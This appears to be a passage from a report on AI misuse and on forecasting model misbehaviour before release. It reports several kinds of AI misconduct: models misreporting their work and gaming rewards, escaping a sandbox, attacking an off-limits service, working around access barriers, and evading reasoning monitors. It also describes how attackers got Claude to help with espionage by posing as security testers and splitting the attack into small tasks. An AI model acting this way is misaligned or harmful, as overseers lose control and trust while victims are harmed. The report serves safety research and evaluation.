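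Some of the methods were less predictable. In its *June 2026 Threat Report*, OpenAI described accounts that invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage a real influencer who was criticising the United States, a tactic it thought was new. It also found a likely Russian operation using ChatGPT to write prompts for video models apparently made by other companies. When an operation uses several companies' models, each developer can learn less about it because it sees only the part that passes through its own models.

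A person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user also asked it to edit status reports about a much wider set of operations, and from those reports OpenAI concluded that Chinese police were running a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. A test that only checked whether ChatGPT refused harmful requests would have counted the refusal as a success without revealing the wider effort.

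In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding assistant, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human help.

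A human operator picked a target, and Claude mapped its network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. In one example, this took Claude one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude then broke in and explored the network. In another case, Claude searched a stolen database for useful intelligence, and a person only checked the results and decided what to take.

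The attackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for legitimate security companies and saying they were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. OpenAI found much the same gap in its controls in 2026, but in that case its own long-running model had put the steps together. Anthropic had already described the method publicly, which suggests that companies don't automatically apply what others have learned about misuse to misalignment in their own models.

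Anthropic had expected AI to become more useful to hackers, but not so quickly. In an extortion campaign the company had found only a few months earlier, people were still closely directing the operation. Skilled red-teamers could have discovered that Claude would carry out an attack split into harmless-looking pieces, but not that a state-backed group was already using it this way against real targets.

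The campaign also revealed that Claude often exaggerated its successes and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic thought this was still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although it would be unwise to rely on models remaining this unreliable.

The attackers' sustained activity exposed them, because at its peak it reached several operations a second, far faster than any person could work. They had already started breaking in by the time they were detected. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began building a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It published no figures on how much sooner the new defences would have caught this group.

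### What Anthropic changed and what spread anyway

Anthropic later looked for patterns across 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much Claude had contributed and how much harm the activity did or could do. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second (Guru, Moix and Klein, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026).

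Some of that rise may reflect better detection. Anthropic also chose accounts it had enough detail to analyse, so they were not a random sample. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how fast hacking with AI is growing, but better evidence of what dangerous users are like.

Among these accounts, the number of techniques used was only weakly related to the risk score, although security analysts have traditionally treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a skilled and well-funded group. The Chinese espionage group scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, no more than dozens of medium-risk users did. It stood out because it had Claude link those techniques together and decide what to do next. Anthropic updated its classifiers to catch the riskiest techniques and started developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous actions.

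About two-thirds of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole group. These figures are useful for deciding which alarms to investigate first, and Anthropic could not have obtained them from a single case or from hired testers following instructions.

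Still, better detection did not stop the method from spreading. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that every class of attacker it had investigated now used the operating model of the 2025 espionage campaign. Anyone can also download tools that reproduce much of it, so banning an account does not stop other people from using the method.

A group apparently linked to Russian espionage used AI to check whether security products could detect its malware. If they could, other AI agents rewrote the malware until they no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker then had to build new ones, but this group had automated most of that work.

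Criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective stole digital keys that companies use to access AI models, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the legitimate customer, so a developer that vets its customers carefully may still be serving a criminal. An internal test with known users is unlikely to reveal this problem.

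### The cases that developers choose to publish

Almost everything known about these campaigns comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. Anthropic says the cases in its latest report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Reporting such cases is a sensible way to warn other defenders, but nobody can tell from them how common misuse is or whether it is growing. To work that out, outsiders would need to know how many accounts each company investigated, how it found them and how much ordinary use it searched.

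The companies also have their own interests. Anthropic ended its account of the espionage campaign by asking why anyone should keep releasing models that hackers can misuse, and answered that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. This may well be true, but Anthropic sells Claude and benefits if people believe it. The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Anthropic partly answers this complaint by publishing technical details that other security teams can use to look for the same attackers, but those details do not let them check how much of the work Claude did.

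Developers can also publish only what they detect. Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. Their safeguards may be working, but the report covered activity only up to August, when the public had had Fable 5 for about nine weeks. Criminals may also have found the older Opus models good enough, or some may have got past the safeguards without Anthropic noticing.

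## How well one model's use predicts the next model's misbehaviour

Developers' misuse reports can't show whether experience with one model helps to anticipate problems with the next, because nobody recorded a prediction first. OpenAI has recorded such predictions for everyday misbehaviour in ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called deployment simulation. The researchers took conversations between users and a released model, had an unreleased successor write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the successor's release, they counted again in its real conversations.

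### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Say a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to the third question, removes GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it, and has GPT-5.4 answer instead. Several hundred thousand such replies give a rough preview of how GPT-5.4 will behave in public. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample conversations at random from recent use of a released model, Y, and cut each one off after a user's message.
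2. Have the candidate model, X, write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any that matter to the list to track.
4. Fix the way of measuring each kind, in practice a set of instructions for a grading model, and use it to forecast how common each will be.
5. After the release, apply the same measurement to real conversations with X and compare.

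Williams and colleagues forecast how often model X will show a given misbehaviour using r(X → Y), the share of replies that show it when X answers model Y's users. They compare this forecast with r(X), the share when X answers its own users. To get the error, they divide the larger rate by the smaller. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies and a result of 15 give an error of 1.5, as do a forecast of 15 and a result of 10. They add half a case to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

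The replay covers only one reply, so it does not capture how a different answer from GPT-5.4 might have changed what a real user asked next. In early experiments, though, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

OpenAI runs the new model itself in these tests, so an accurate forecast shows that people ask the old and new models for similar things, not that the two models behave alike. The old release provides many realistic questions, which is useful, but much less so than evidence about the new model's aims would be.

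### What OpenAI forecast

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and excluded temporary chats, file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, outside developers and OpenAI staff. The sample therefore leaves out some of the people a developer would most like to monitor, since a careful criminal might well choose a temporary chat.

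A grading model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of misalignment, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

The simulation was compared with two other methods. The first is Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's standard test, which consists of real requests that got earlier models to misbehave and covers nine of the content categories. The second assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one did.

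For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the OpenAI researchers made their forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. So they finished the main GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, but before seeing the results.

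### Which way the rates would move

The simulation was good at predicting whether a large change would be an increase or a decrease. Across the three launches, 13 of the rates for harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

Half of the standard test's six misses concerned extremism. Every model passed all the extremism prompts, so the test could not detect any change, although the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which the standard test also got wrong. The simulation forecast a fall of about a third, but the real rate rose by about two-thirds.

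The simulation had no such advantage with smaller changes. It predicted 8 of the other 14 correctly and the standard test predicted 9, both about as good as chance. OpenAI can reasonably care more about the large changes, but it cannot know in advance which changes will be large. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the standard test 16 times.

The sizes of the forecasts were also fairly accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in model after model. A forecaster who knew only that would still get a high correlation.

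The simulation predicted the exact GPT-5.4 rates more closely than the standard test in 6 of 9 categories. If the two methods were equally good, an advantage this large would occur by chance a little less than 5% of the time. However, the researchers found and corrected an error in the standard test's forecasts after seeing the results, and they say the comparison should not count as confirmation. With the forecasts registered before the release, that probability was about 13%. The evidence that the simulation beats the standard test is therefore stronger for the direction of large changes than for exact rates.

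### Why the old rate was hard to beat

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of its successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched.

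| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast's error | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
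| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation gave OpenAI a good warning that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, but no warning about emotional dependence.

The researchers compared the methods with a score that measures how surprising the real results would be to someone who believed the forecast. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* cases in *N* replies, the score is −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*, and lower is better. Common kinds of misbehaviour carry a lot of weight in this score. Without one of them, fabricated facts, where the model states something that its own reasoning treats as untrue, the simulation would have come out ahead.

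OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives in that category, which gives OpenAI reason to distrust its figures there. It would be unfair to drop the category just because the method did badly on it, but the result depends too heavily on this one doubtful measurement to be conclusive either way.

The no-change forecast still did well enough to be some evidence for the continuity that OpenAI's strategy assumes. In 9 of the 20 categories, the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old model's rate predicted the new one's well. It predicted poorly in the other 11, including extremist content, which became about five times as common. The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of those 11. This comparison somewhat favours the simulation, since a forecast of no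 change is bound to do badly wherever the rate changed a lot. But those are the categories a developer needs warning about, and the old model's record can't provide that warning.

These were also small steps between models in one series, released over about seven months. In the typical category, rates varied more over time within a single model than between one model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI adjusts a model's instructions while people are using it. In the most changeable categories, however, the biggest shifts came with a new model, so the old record predicts least well when a new model has changed most.

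### The calculator-hacking miss

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. It is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing the task as intended. The researchers later ran their automated search on a simulated GPT-5.1 release and concluded that the search would have found the behaviour in advance. This was the only significant new misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so the search has had only one success, on a fairly common fault that OpenAI already knew about.

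For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The forecast implied that the problem had almost gone away, but it had tripled.

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from ChatGPT, or because users ask the new model different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages in the simulation. The difference between that rate, r(5.4 → 5.4), and the real rate, r(5.4), comes from the environment. The difference between r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4 → 5.4) comes from the change in users' messages. The ratios multiply:

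r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

If the environment halves a rate and the old messages double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right only by coincidence.

Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was underestimated by a factor of 21, so the environment must have made it look at least eight times rarer than it was. The researchers suspect this happened mainly because they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a problem they say they have since fixed.

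This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't control what users will ask next year. It also suggests that messages to one GPT-5 model were a good substitute for messages to the next. But the researchers warn that this may not hold after a sudden change in what models can do. If people had only chatted with a model and never asked it to run their servers, their old conversations would be little help in predicting how its successor would do that job.

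A developer can't do the full split before a release because the split requires the new model's real users. But the developer can test the environment in advance by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model and comparing the result with that model's real record.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Simulation should also reduce evaluation awareness, because models easily recognise most traditional tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test or was thinking about how its developer oversees it.

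| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classed as tests | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

The model recognised traditional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Real users whose conversations looked like tests were often trying out the model or asking for help with homework. Awareness of being tested also appeared to influence the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulation.

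This is the simulation's clearest advantage over traditional tests. A model might still be able to tell a replay from real use, because the detector had to separate tests from real use in general and did not compare real conversations with replayed ones. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a successor continuing another model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

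The lower rates of suspicion in the simulation may even be a minor flaw, since the simulation may have had slightly fewer glitches than real use. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models grow suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this explains why they were less suspicious in simulations that did not imitate tools.

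### Simulating agents that use tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files, and the files will have changed by the time anyone replays its work. OpenAI could let the new model act on live systems, but then the model might cause the damage the test was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. This model could see what the tools had originally returned and look up examples of past commands and their results. It could also run commands safely in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and it had read-only access to network services.

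To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real continuation and one simulated one, and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. However, the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulation and the judge against each other, so the judge was not independent.

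OpenAI has since checked one of these forecasts against real internal use. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation predicted GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that series, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI's monitoring found increases of similar size. The replayed work came partly from GPT-5.5 and partly from an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the earlier model's use. The result is still good evidence that the method can work for agents.

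The simulation was also easier to spot this time. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, mistook the simulated version for the real one in only 42% of cases. This may mean that stronger models are better at noticing simulated tools. If so, developers will have to keep improving the simulation just to keep it as convincing as before.

The simulation is also weakest where agents are most likely to surprise a developer, because the original tool outputs help less when the new model acts very differently from the old one. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, got out of its sandbox through a previously unknown weakness. A simulation that didn't include that weakness would probably have shown the command failing, and the model would have looked safe.

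Someone must then notice the misbehaviour in the records. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested whether its monitor for coding agents could recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour by removing the known categories from its instructions, one at a time. Of the cases it had previously rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, the monitor still rated 95% at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so the monitor could have flagged a serious new kind of misbehaviour in the simulation without any reviewer reading the case. OpenAI said it was building further checks to show reviewers unusual cases with lower ratings.

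### Forecasting with conversations that anyone can use

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

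Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

These results are promising for outside auditors, but they weaken one argument for releasing every generation. If questions people asked GPT-3.5 can predict GPT-5.4's faults to within a factor of about 2.5, a developer doesn't need recent conversations to make a rough forecast for a chatbot. Recent conversations improved the forecasts only moderately, and a developer could probably collect enough of them from a limited group of users, at least for common faults. The argument for fresh data is stronger for agents, whose work depends on tools and files that people weren't using with AI in 2023.

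OpenAI employees also ran the WildChat experiment, and they tested only OpenAI's models on conversations that people had had with OpenAI's models. They don't know whether WildChat would predict misbehaviour as well for another company's models, and they encourage other laboratories to test this.

### Forecasts in later system cards

A forecast is most useful when the forecaster has to score it afterwards. The same point appears in the forum post on the study, as a call for "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses". OpenAI has been slower to produce the scorecards than the forecasts.

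In April 2026, OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour. It promised to make such comparisons a priority. The improvements were probably worth making, but a developer that changes its method before every launch will never build a record that outsiders can judge.

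For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol replying to GPT-5.5's users, and reported how the rates of misbehaviour changed between the two. This comparison removes any error that affects both models equally, but not an error that affects one more than the other. For instance, if the simulation catches only half of each model's harassment, it will still show correctly that harassment has doubled.

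OpenAI predicted about 40% more forbidden sexual content, about 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health, 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large at most 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories at once. With 20 categories, chance could produce about two false alarms even if nothing had changed, so one or two of these four changes may not be real.

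It also checked the simulation on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it already knew. The median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment, though several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking in the simulation. That result is less reassuring because an earlier version of the same method missed about 95% of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since improved the simulation, and the forecast may well be right, but only the actual rate can show whether it is.

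Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for its next major model. Astra produced about half as many warnings of severe misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to bypass Codex's automatic review of its actions, which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to do in 5% of cases.

Astra may have triggered fewer warnings because it behaves better, or because its misbehaviour is harder to detect. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that its monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing from its reasoning, had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. The graders rely on that reasoning to detect misalignment, so they could miss more of it in Astra. A fall in warnings is easier to trust when monitorability has stayed the same.

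### Harms too rare to appear

Even a perfect simulation with a perfect grader would miss very rare failures. If OpenAI replayed 300,000 conversations and found no cases of some harm, it could say with 95% confidence only that the harm occurs less than about once in 100,000 replies. This is because a harm with rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)^300,000 of never appearing, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/300,000. A harm at that rate would occur about 10,000 times in a billion replies.

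This limit hardly matters for rude answers, but it matters a great deal for usable instructions for a weapon. To bring it down to one case in a billion replies, OpenAI would have to replay about three billion conversations without finding a case. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

OpenAI can rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only at even higher rates. Williams and colleagues found no new kinds in about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real replies, but this ruled out only faults that occurred at least 2.86 times per 100,000 replies. Even that assumed the search would never overlook a fault that appeared ten times in the sample.

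Some researchers try to forecast rare failures before they happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each request was to produce a particular harmful response. The highest probability they found rose predictably as they tried more requests, so they could extend the trend to far more requests than they had tested, in some cases up to a thousand times as many. If the trend could be extended that far from 300,000 replayed conversations, the forecast would cover 300 million.

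Other methods make the model produce rare failures more often, then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses this idea to estimate the chance that a given request will lead to a harmful reply, without sending the request millions of times. Progress on the related problem of finding realistic examples of failures has been modest. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), a test of ways to generate such examples, no earlier training method beat the simple approach of collecting real examples of the behaviour and training a copy of the model on them. That approach is little use when a failure is so rare that nobody has an example.

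All of these methods assume that failures occur more or less at random, so they would do little to expose a model that misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught.

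## Whether fixes carry over to later models

A developer that forecasts a fault in its next model still has to fix it, and fixing one model does not automatically fix the next. Each new model has its own training, which can undo good behaviour as easily as bad. Developers can reuse a test or a classifier because it is separate from the model, although it may work less well on a model that behaves differently. OpenAI has published enough about its recent models for readers to follow its fixes for several faults, including flattering users, helping hackers and going beyond what the user authorised.

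### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

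The update had already been through a small staged release. It generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some of the in-house experts who then tried the model felt that it was slightly off. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who had the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the experts' unease.

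This trial was very unlikely to reveal the fault, because people tend to like being flattered. A larger trial would have measured their approval more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

The user approval that served as evidence that the model was good had also helped to make it sycophantic. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward in training. Its early assessment was that these ratings favoured agreeable answers and, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

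Public use exposed the model's sycophancy within two days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This protected current users, but restoring an old version doesn't prevent the same fault in the next one. For later models, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over faults such as deception, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence was its testers' judgement.

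A closely related fault, encouraging emotional dependence, still got worse. Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT did this about two and a half times as often with GPT-5.4, which came out almost a year after the rollback, as with GPT-5.2. This is not quite the same as flattery, but OpenAI had reason to watch for it because in 2025 it had named emotional reliance as something its researchers studied and its launch process did not yet cover.

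OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled emotional reliance better than GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations with simulated users. OpenAI used long conversations because some faults appear only after many exchanges. Such results can depend on how the simulated users talk. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a paper showing that a model's sycophancy varies with how people phrase their messages. A model could therefore pass a sycophancy test and still flatter people who phrase their messages differently from the test.

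The process has worked better for factual errors. OpenAI keeps conversations in which users flagged an earlier model's mistake and tests new models on them. In these tests, Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the mistake the user had flagged. User feedback helped here but did harm with GPT-4o, probably because people can check a reported factual error, while a thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased.

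### Cyber safeguards from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since. These safeguards include trained refusals, classifiers, searching for misuse afterwards, and acting against the people responsible.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly improved the classifiers, adding some that read the model's internal activity. It also extended its defences to universal jailbreaks that its automated red-teaming had found. With Astra, it worked more on the model's own refusals. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky, and began looking for abuse by those accounts across several conversations. Checking across conversations should help against attackers who split a job into harmless-looking pieces, as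 the group that misused Claude Code did in 2025.

OpenAI also reruns the jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds of testing to check that each new model still resists them. This simple check becomes more useful as the collection of jailbreaks grows.

On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap probably overstates the improvement. According to the system card, OpenAI had automated attackers write the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on a random 10% of harmful requests, independently of each other. The old model would score 0% and the new one about 90% on a test built entirely from the old model's failures, even though the two are equally safe.

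OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half the prompts in the fixed set from an attacker it had not used in training Astra. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that change their approach over several messages, and OpenAI says these were quite different from the ones in Astra's training. Astra seems to have learned something more general than how to resist specific known attacks.

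Even a 91.5% refusal rate leaves many attempts for the other layers to stop. If an attacker made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, Astra would refuse all ten only about 41% of the time. The same calculation with Sol's refusal rate gives about 0.5%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who gets past the refusals still has to get past the classifiers. But the calculation shows why OpenAI also reports how well its models resist attacks as the number of attempts grows.

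OpenAI and an outside security firm, Gray Swan, have both tested a related safeguard, the defense against prompt injections. In these attacks, text on a web page or in an email contains instructions for an AI agent that did not come from its user. In OpenAI's test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% with Astra, an 18-fold improvement. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks of its own and estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts had fallen from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold improvement. The two figures measure different things, but Gray Swan's is the better guide to how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker, because OpenAI had trained Astra using the same automated approach to attack that it used in its test.

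### How long it takes to break the safeguards

The time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and some companies protected their models much better than others.

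This is the best independent evidence that safeguards have improved from one generation to the next, but a 40-fold improvement is less reassuring than it sounds. If a jailbreak used to take ten minutes, it would now take less than seven hours, or about one working day. An attacker has to do that work only once and can then share the result with everyone else.

Attackers can also apply what they learn to later models. In February 2026, two months after the government published those figures, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI found the technique before reporting any criminal use of it, but automation could make the hours of human work needed for an attack a poor measure of safety. A developer that has to improve its defences at every launch just to keep attacks equally difficult is not really increasing its lead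 over attackers.

### A monitor that learns less from a newer model

OpenAI's misalignment monitors read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. The company first ran them on its own staff's use of its models, then built a similar system for Astra's public users. But such monitoring works best if each new model's reasoning still shows its intentions, and Astra's reasoning shows less than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. It is usually shorter and sometimes empty.

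Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. To measure this, OpenAI gives a model a problem along with an instruction about its reasoning, such as to write only in lower-case letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a history question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered the question correctly.

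A model with that much control could leave out whatever would give it away. OpenAI tested this by instructing models to carry out a hidden act of sabotage during an ordinary coding task. Astra was substantially better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only its reasoning. A specially designed monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught nearly every case. OpenAI ordered the sabotage, so the test does not show that Astra would do this without being told to. In some other tests, though, merely knowing about a monitor led Astra to try to evade it, which did not happen with Sol.

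OpenAI does not seem to have intended this. The company is fairly confident that it did not directly reward the model for how its reasoning looked. It found that Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, but it is still looking for the cause. A safeguard that worked on one model can thus weaken on the next as a side effect of training, even if the developer does not change the safeguard. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

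### Staying within scope, and two tests that disagree

After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI needed to know whether its next model would also attack systems outside its task. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark those agents had been working on, where a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI planted a second copy of the flag in a nearby service that was easier to break into but wasn't part of the task. OpenAI didn't tell the model to leave this service alone, because it wanted to see whether the model would understand that on its own.

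At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the off-limits service in 55.4% of runs, slightly below the 56% OpenAI reported two days earlier. Astra never did so, solving the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs and failing honestly in the rest. OpenAI says it had not trained Astra on situations built to resemble this test, but had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks and wanted to know whether that training would carry over.

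Other tests support the same conclusion. When blocked by a barrier such as a denied login, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote that test after finishing Astra's training. In simulated office work, with no instructions about when to ask for approval, Sol caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the default instructions, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Much of the protection for Sol thus came from a written policy that OpenAI could give to any model, while Astra needed the policy much less.

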